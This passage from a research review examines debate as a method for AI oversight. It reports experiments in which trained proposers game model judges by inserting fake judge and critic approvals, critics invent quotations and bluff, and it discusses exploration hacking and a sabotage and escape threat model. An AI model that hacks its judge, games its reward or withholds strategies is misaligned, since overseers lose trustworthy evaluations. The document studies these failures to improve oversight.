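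The gap between experts and judges may also have been too small for the stronger models and too large for Gemma. This would fit the 2024 pattern, where the weakest judge and the judge equal to the experts both did worse with debate. Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly, and they treat this explanation as tentative. They also had no outside specialists check their statements.

In further tests they told model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a true belief improved from 91 to 93 percent, while those with a false belief fell from 13 to 8 percent. Both groups seem to have picked out the arguments that suited their belief. Consultancy, which uses a single expert, had the opposite effect, lowering the first group to 75 percent and raising the second to 21 percent. But the models were told to answer from an assigned point of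 view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some of this may be role-play.

The effect of the assigned beliefs varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent, and GPT-4o's from 54 to 61. Rahman and colleagues had found that GPT-4o judged debates better when given a human participant's background and beliefs (78.5 percent) than when given none (69.8 percent). Carro and colleagues found no such advantage over judges without assigned beliefs. Neither study gives good reason to expect a model to judge as a person with the same beliefs would.

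### Arguments designed to exploit bias

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) told the experts to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. The experts in the experiments above tried to persuade, but had no such instruction. The paper uses four detective stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a party in a carpeted apartment. The thief wore pointed heels, which leave marks in the carpet, and an innocent guest wore a suit with large pockets.

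Two language models argued over which suspect was guilty, with three speeches each. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to use one of four devices:

- *anchoring*, which keeps returning to facts that the side presented at the start;
- *fallacies*, such as a false choice between two options;
- *jargon*, which makes a point sound more professional without adding to it;
- *verbosity*, which makes the same case at greater length.

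They applied each device equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. Including one plain debate per story, there were 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story, so these judges did lack the source. But the evidence hardly changed between versions, apart from the extra supporting reason in the verbose speeches, so the experiment could isolate the effect of presentation.

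Participants sided with the manipulated side in 174 of 297 debates (59 percent). If the devices had no effect, about half would be expected. Among participants who also explained their verdict, the figure was 121 of 196 (62 percent). Liu and colleagues estimate the average shift at 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, and none was statistically significant on its own.

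Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The shift is therefore probably larger than such manipulations would produce without selection. But training also selects for manipulations that work, because the expert repeats whatever has won before.

The results also differed by side, which the pooled figure doesn't show. In the plain debates, 71 percent of participants chose the side that spoke first. That share was 67 percent when the first side's speeches were manipulated and 50 percent when the second side's were. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so the pattern may be due to chance, but these data don't show that the devices helped a side that was already ahead.

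Using one of the devices helped a debater more than being right did. Participants identified the culprit only about 52 percent of the time across all debates, so being right gained a debater about 3 points, while using a device gained 8.6 points whether the accusation was true or false. The stories were difficult by design, because the rival suspect was the innocent character whom readers had most often blamed. Still, an expert trained on these verdicts would have had more reason to work on its style than on its accuracy. If both sides used the same devices, the effects might cancel, but the verdicts would still depend very little on who was guilty.

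Warning judges about manipulation may not be enough. Participants reported biased reasoning in 55 percent of the manipulated debates and 49 percent of the plain ones. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48 percent versus 63 percent), but they were no better at finding the culprit, because the manipulated side was telling the truth half the time. Paying attention to evidence looks more promising. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons.

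Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first were also the two that participants found easiest. With only four stories, nobody can tell an effect of speaking order from a difference in difficulty.

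### Errors that voting removes

An obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several judges and take a vote. How well this works depends on whether their errors are random or systematic. Random errors, such as misreading a number, differ from judge to judge. Systematic errors recur whenever the same cause is present. For example, most people find a longer speech more convincing.

Suppose judges answer 100 questions with two options each, and each judge is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of seven judges will be right on about 87 questions. If they all get the same 30 questions wrong, the majority will be right on only 70, however many judges vote.

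Most judges make both accidental and systematic errors. Suppose each judge is right 90 percent of the time on 70 ordinary questions and 30 percent of the time on 30 misleading ones. A single judge gets 72 right on average. Seven judges deciding by majority vote get nearly all the ordinary questions right but only about 13 percent of the misleading ones, for a total of about 74. A very large panel gets exactly 70 right, fewer than a single judge, because voting removes the accidental errors but makes the systematic ones certain.

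That is a problem if an expert chooses the arguments. A misleading argument that fools one judge 70 percent of the time will fool a majority of seven about 87 percent of the time. An expert needs predictable errors to exploit, and model judges make them. In 14 of the 20 combinations of pairing and format that Elasky and colleagues tested, at least 70 percent of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers. People call it *judge hacking* when an expert learns to win through such errors. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, the unopposed expert's tricks included announcing that the judge was convinced.

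*SLMJury* (2026) shows that voting can add little when judges share their errors. Its best single judge correctly classified answers as right or wrong 89.55 percent of the time. The best of ten three-judge panels reached 89.61 percent, but could have reached about 97 percent if the judges' errors had been independent. Judges who discussed the answer with each other did worse than the strongest of them alone.

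### Juries of people and juries of models

Carro and colleagues tested juries on the same debates. When they combined people's verdicts by majority, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When they gave more confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest for any human protocol (p = 0.028 for both increases).

Most of this gain came from the debate. The researchers formed these juries afterwards from people who had taken part in other conditions, and single judges in the pooled data were right about 61 percent of the time after reading the debate. Majority voting therefore added a point or so, and weighting by confidence about four. Weighting helped because more confident judges were right more often. Those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues' most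 confident participants were right less than half the time, so weighting by confidence could also lower accuracy. Discussion did not improve the human juries' accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before they talked and 62.2 percent after.

For juries of models, no method significantly improved on the judges' beliefs before the debate, and seven judges did no better than three. When all the jurors were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had to agree, discussion lowered accuracy from 49 to 44 percent, mainly because it led juries with a well-informed majority to abandon the right answer. When jurors did not have to agree, those in the minority changed their verdict 25 percent of the time and those in the majority 8 percent. The jurors who changed their verdict were more often the ones who had been right.

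Seven jurors from a mix of models, with different assigned backgrounds, improved from 58 to 64 percent by discussing the debate (p = 0.006). In these juries, a minority that was wrong gave way more often than one that was right. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they can't tell which mattered. They also did not test voting in mixed juries.

Carro and colleagues designed these tests partly in response to Voudouris, Witte and Akata's *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). According to their summary of its argument, systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and a diverse jury may reduce the risk, but a jury with a shared bias will reach the same wrong verdict by majority vote, however large it is. The danger is greatest if the debater can steer the dispute to a claim that judges get wrong, which may be possible in protocols that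 narrow an argument to one step. For a diverse jury to help, its members must get different claims wrong, and whoever assembles it must be able to tell that they do.

Even then, a jury's average accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do against an expert who searches for its weak points. Suppose seven jurors each independently misjudge 10 percent of claims. A majority will be wrong on only about 0.3 percent of claims, which is excellent if the claims arrive at random. But among a thousand claims that an expert could build an argument on, about three will still fool the jury, and the expert needs to find only one. Carro and colleagues assigned the statements that their experts had to defend, so their results apply to claims that arrive at random, not to claims that an expert picks to fool the jury.

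## What happens when experts are trained on the verdicts

Training can lead an expert to a judge's weak points even if the expert isn't looking for them, because it makes the answers the judge accepts more frequent. A test of the judge on the expert's current answers therefore measures its accuracy on a mix of answers that will soon change.

### Which errors training finds

Some model judges will accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 such patterns to see which a policy would learn to exploit first. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. From these rates they calculated the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded responses showing it in each training step. If the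 policy writes 256 responses per step, 2 percent of them show the pattern, and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, the exposure is about 3.

Policies learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most readily in only 6. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation less well than guessing. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs, but a judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one of three.

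Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning, because the original policy produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. In three runs without planted patterns, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. So a serious weakness in a judge may do no harm until the expert happens to produce a response that exploits it. Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, which are the ones people most need debate for. The algorithm compares eight responses to the same problem, and on a hard problem a fake that the judge accepts may be the only response rewarded, so training reinforces it more strongly.

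A judge can also accept wrong answers that look like honest work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school-level word problems. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer. This judge was about five times the size of the policy. It accepted 22 percent of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 54 percent later in training. Weaker judges eventually accepted 76 to 99 percent. Averaged over runs, accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12 pairings of policy and judge. Rewarding the larger policy from an answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 points.

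Kenton and colleagues expect judge hacking to be worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In Wang's experiment, the amount of hacking depended more clearly on how well the judge could initially tell right answers from wrong ones than on the judge's lead over the policy. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

The judge's initial skill was a useful guide for Wang but not for Lyu and colleagues, probably because Wang tested judges on the same kind of plausible wrong answer that training then made more common. The lone braces in Lyu and colleagues' work almost never appear in an ordinary test.

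### Training with and without a critic

Researchers had trained language models to debate before 2026. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used two-option questions about QuALITY stories. They fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. Without fine-tuning, the judge was overconfident and agreed with a consultant 72 percent of the time. The judge became more accurate as the debaters learned to win. But the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether training on verdicts improves an expert's own answers.

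In their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its answer. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. Both players could reason privately before writing their visible responses, and the judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right.

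In the two conditions with a judge, the researchers used an answer key only to measure accuracy. In a third condition, they used it as the reward, to show how much training could achieve with perfect verdicts.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak |
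| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. The comparison is also based on only three runs without a critic and four with one.

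The last column matters more than the difference in peaks, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training the unopposed proposer. The table therefore shows the unopposed proposer at its best.

To follow the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 63 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.61. If the proposer learns to get 27 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the MCC falls to 0. The judge still gives 66 correct verdicts out of 100, but it now accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, so the proposer gains nothing by being right. During training, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but remained stable for much longer with one.

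### What the experts learned

The unopposed proposer learned to write the judge's verdict into its solutions. When training was 30 percent complete, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments in the voice of the judge or a critic, and when training was 60 percent complete, almost all did. The proposer also used authoritative language, took shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

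In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the letter on top. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the rest of the day. The proposer reasoned that each of the first seven letters may or may not still be in the pile, which gives 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 possibilities. It assumed that letter 9 always arrives before the secretary types anything else in the afternoon. But letter 9 could arrive later, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If *j* of the first seven letters remain, there are therefore *j* + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the correct total is 704. The proposer filled its solution with remarks in which an absent critic finds no flaws and the judge calls the logic clean. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted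 it.

Such tricks work on almost any problem. Kenton and colleagues found that gains in the judge's reward carried over to new problems more fully than gains in reward from the answer key. They suggest that the judge makes much the same errors from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, the expert may learn to use a trick everywhere after it works on only a few problems.

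Proposers who faced a critic did not develop these tricks, although they still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. Their critics mostly pointed to skipped steps or unjustified claims. The critics also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number could be complex, and this sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

In one case, a short critique was enough for the judge to reject a wrong answer. The problem asked for the smallest value of a product built from three positive numbers. The proposer turned it into a cubic equation that needed three positive solutions, but checked only a weaker condition. The critic replied that the equation has only one real solution at the value the proposer had chosen, so no three positive numbers could produce that minimum.

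Kenton and colleagues also matched proposers and critics from points 5 percent apart in training. Critics improved during roughly the first quarter of training and proposers during the first 40 percent. The results showed no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which experts forget how to expose lies and then start lying again.

However, debate reached its peak more slowly because only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The researchers also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

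Two simpler remedies failed. One had the proposer write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later. The other had the judge pick the better of two solutions, and the policy learned to exploit this faster than it exploited the judge in ordinary training without a critic. The second result suggests that factored evaluation could be exploited too, since its judge also chooses between two answers. But the judge in this experiment had no subquestions to help it.

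### Critics who exploit the judge

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 all stopped critics from winning through length alone, and accuracy was similar at each limit. But at 150 words, critics were already becoming more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and they occasionally dominated the game. Although a critic that wins almost every debate is easy to notice without an answer key, a limit that is only slightly too loose may be harder to detect.

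Telling the critics to be honest did not restrain them. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end they rarely did. The "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions, led to the same quibbling as the prompt that told them to attack.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Critics now won by inventing quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Most of their valid objections concerned copying mistakes.

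Even so, the weakened judge did better with a critic than without one, and best when the proposer could reply. With the reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had with the standard judge and no reply. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, a reply didn't help. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals added almost nothing, but their critics had never trained on verdicts. A reply may become useful only when critics have learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluffs alone. The proposers replied with capital letters and accusations, but the judge did pay more attention to the mathematics.

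A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, went worse for the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, proposers became more accurate while critics won through spurious objections. The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the weaker of two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. Critics learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. When critics could speak twice, they first called the solution correct, then denounced it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same shift happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

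Proposers can improve even when the judge rejects most right answers. If the judge accepts 20 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, proposers are still rewarded more often for being right. But the more right answers the judge rejects, the lower the maximum possible difference between the two rates.

Kenton and colleagues see problem difficulty as a key difference between the experiments. Wells and colleagues' policy could already solve most of its problems, which may be why they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). A critic that sees mostly correct solutions has fewer chances to practice finding real errors.

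The word limit and the judge's ability are the likelier reasons why one judge held up and the other did not. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the judge gave way when there was no word limit, and a weakened version of the judge believed bluffs. The critic's rules alone can't explain the difference, because the critic in their main experiment was also rewarded only for a rejection and also had the last word. To find out how much each factor matters, someone would have to vary them one at a time.

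### Whether the critic needs training

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training a proposer against a frozen, untrained critic gave similar or worse results than training with no critic, and they concluded that the two must learn together. An untrained critic would be safer if it worked as well as a trained one, because it has not learned to exploit the judge.

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment found almost the opposite in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). They imitated training with *best-of-N* selection, which means sampling several answers and keeping the one the judge rates highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. If an answer has rank *r* among *N*, with *N* the judge's favorite, the probability that a best-of-*n* selection picks it is

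(r/N)<sup>n</sup> − ((r − 1)/N)<sup>n</sup>

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the judge's favorite has an 18 percent chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent if the solution is picked at random. The researchers could therefore increase the pressure on the proposer or the critic separately without writing new answers.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions the judge favored raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques gave no significant further gain on programs, grid puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the proposer reply helped on programs and puzzles but made results worse on proofs.

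Selection can reward a critique that contains a wrong calculation, as one of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every node of a tree. For a center with two neighbors, its formula gave 6. One critique also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, and the judge gave the program a 59 percent chance of being right. Another critique calculated 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, and the input does refute the program, but the correct number is 5. The first step reaches one neighbor, the second returns to the center, and reaching the other neighbor takes three more on average. The judge reached the right verdict because of a wrong calculation, and it might have accepted a similar calculation against a correct program.

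The disagreement about untrained critics remains open. Best-of-ten selection is much weaker than training, and it can't teach the proposer anything that carries over to other questions. In real training, a proposer could learn which errors a frozen critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment's critics also had no private reasoning, so they often listed several false flaws before finding a true one, which made the judge suspicious. The main tests covered only 28 questions.

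### Checking the objection outside the debate

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the critic's reward stopped rising early. To see whether it could improve further, they froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. This resembles the discrimination-critique gap, but the obstacle may be the judge, whose votes may be too noisy to learn from or whose first impression may be too hard to change.

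If something other than the judge can test an objection, the critic doesn't have to convince anyone. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method of this kind, called reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. The critic names one fact in a biography that is probably wrong, or one test that a program will probably fail, and an outside tool checks it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the proposer gets the opposite. An invented objection fails the check, so the critic has no reason to write persuasively.

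The method also needs fewer checks. An answer is correct only if every part passes, so checking the worst part is enough, provided the critic can find it. When Qwen3-8B was trained to write eight-sentence biographies, the method used 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for a method that checks every fact. The share of correct facts rose from 65 percent before training to 88.9 percent, slightly above the 86.7 percent achieved by checking every fact. Training on a fixed reward model, which scores the whole text without checking facts, reached 72.3 percent.

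The trained model's biographies contained on average about 24 correct facts and 3 wrong ones, so a critic choosing at random would find an error only 11 percent of the time. *RLAC* reports that critics trained alongside the proposer work better than fixed ones, which agrees with Kenton and colleagues. The outside check prevents the critic from using its training to mislead a gullible judge.

However, the same fact-checking tool supplied both the rewards and the final scores for the biographies, so some of the gain could come from learning the tool's mistakes. Some objections also can't be checked with a tool. A judge can run a program on a test input or look up a date of birth on Wikipedia, but neither can show whether a research plan neglects an important possibility.

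### What a safety case needs beyond accurate verdicts

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) asked what such an argument would require if developers relied on debate training. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work by reporting false results. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a data center with no outside connection, and developers reset it after perhaps 12 hours.

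The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought both experts close to their best strategies in the debate game.
2. Experts who play this well make mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share small.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

Accurate verdicts mainly support the second claim. That claim also requires reliable judgments of the final subclaims, by people or models that simulate them, and a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, so their sketch also needs stable arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of that protocol, using questions about long texts with verifiable answers. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the incentives still failed in practice.

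The first claim, convergence, is hard to establish because a plateau in reward doesn't show that the experts have found their best strategies. Kenton and colleagues found that play was fairly stable after 40 percent of training, but neighboring versions of a model may share the same weaknesses. Their critic's reward also leveled off early, although the same model could learn to classify solutions well.

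An expert might also deliberately avoid certain behaviors that would earn a high reward, so training can't reinforce them. This is called *exploration hacking*. For instance, a critic might know a decisive counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. If the critic never uses the argument, the judge can't reward it, and every verdict may still be reasonable given what the judge has read.

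Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out, and expect to need new ways of examining a model's internal workings. The partial tests they suggest include keeping one expert fixed and training its opponent further, to see whether the fixed expert's reward drops. Developers could also let a trusted model sample many strategies, to estimate how much reward a capable model ought to find. One advantage of the approach is that developers only need evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, and don't have to define or detect scheming.

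Kenton and colleagues ran a mild version of such a test by instructing the proposer to give wrong but convincing answers. At first the proposer sometimes admitted that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without the instruction. But a proposer that follows a prompt imperfectly will sometimes solve the problem correctly, and training can reward those attempts, whereas a proposer engaged in exploration hacking would withhold them.

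The last two claims concern what happens after training. Buhl and colleagues assume a *low-stakes* setting, in which the worst damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a false result can waste at most two days of work and developers retrain the system after every 20 results, they can lose at most 40 days before a correction. If a single answer could help the system escape the data center, a low average error rate would offer little protection.

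Buhl and colleagues do not think their sketch can yet support a strong argument that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. For debate, this would mean working out what harm a wrong verdict could do before choosing the judge and the rules, which are hard to change once the experts have learned to win under them.
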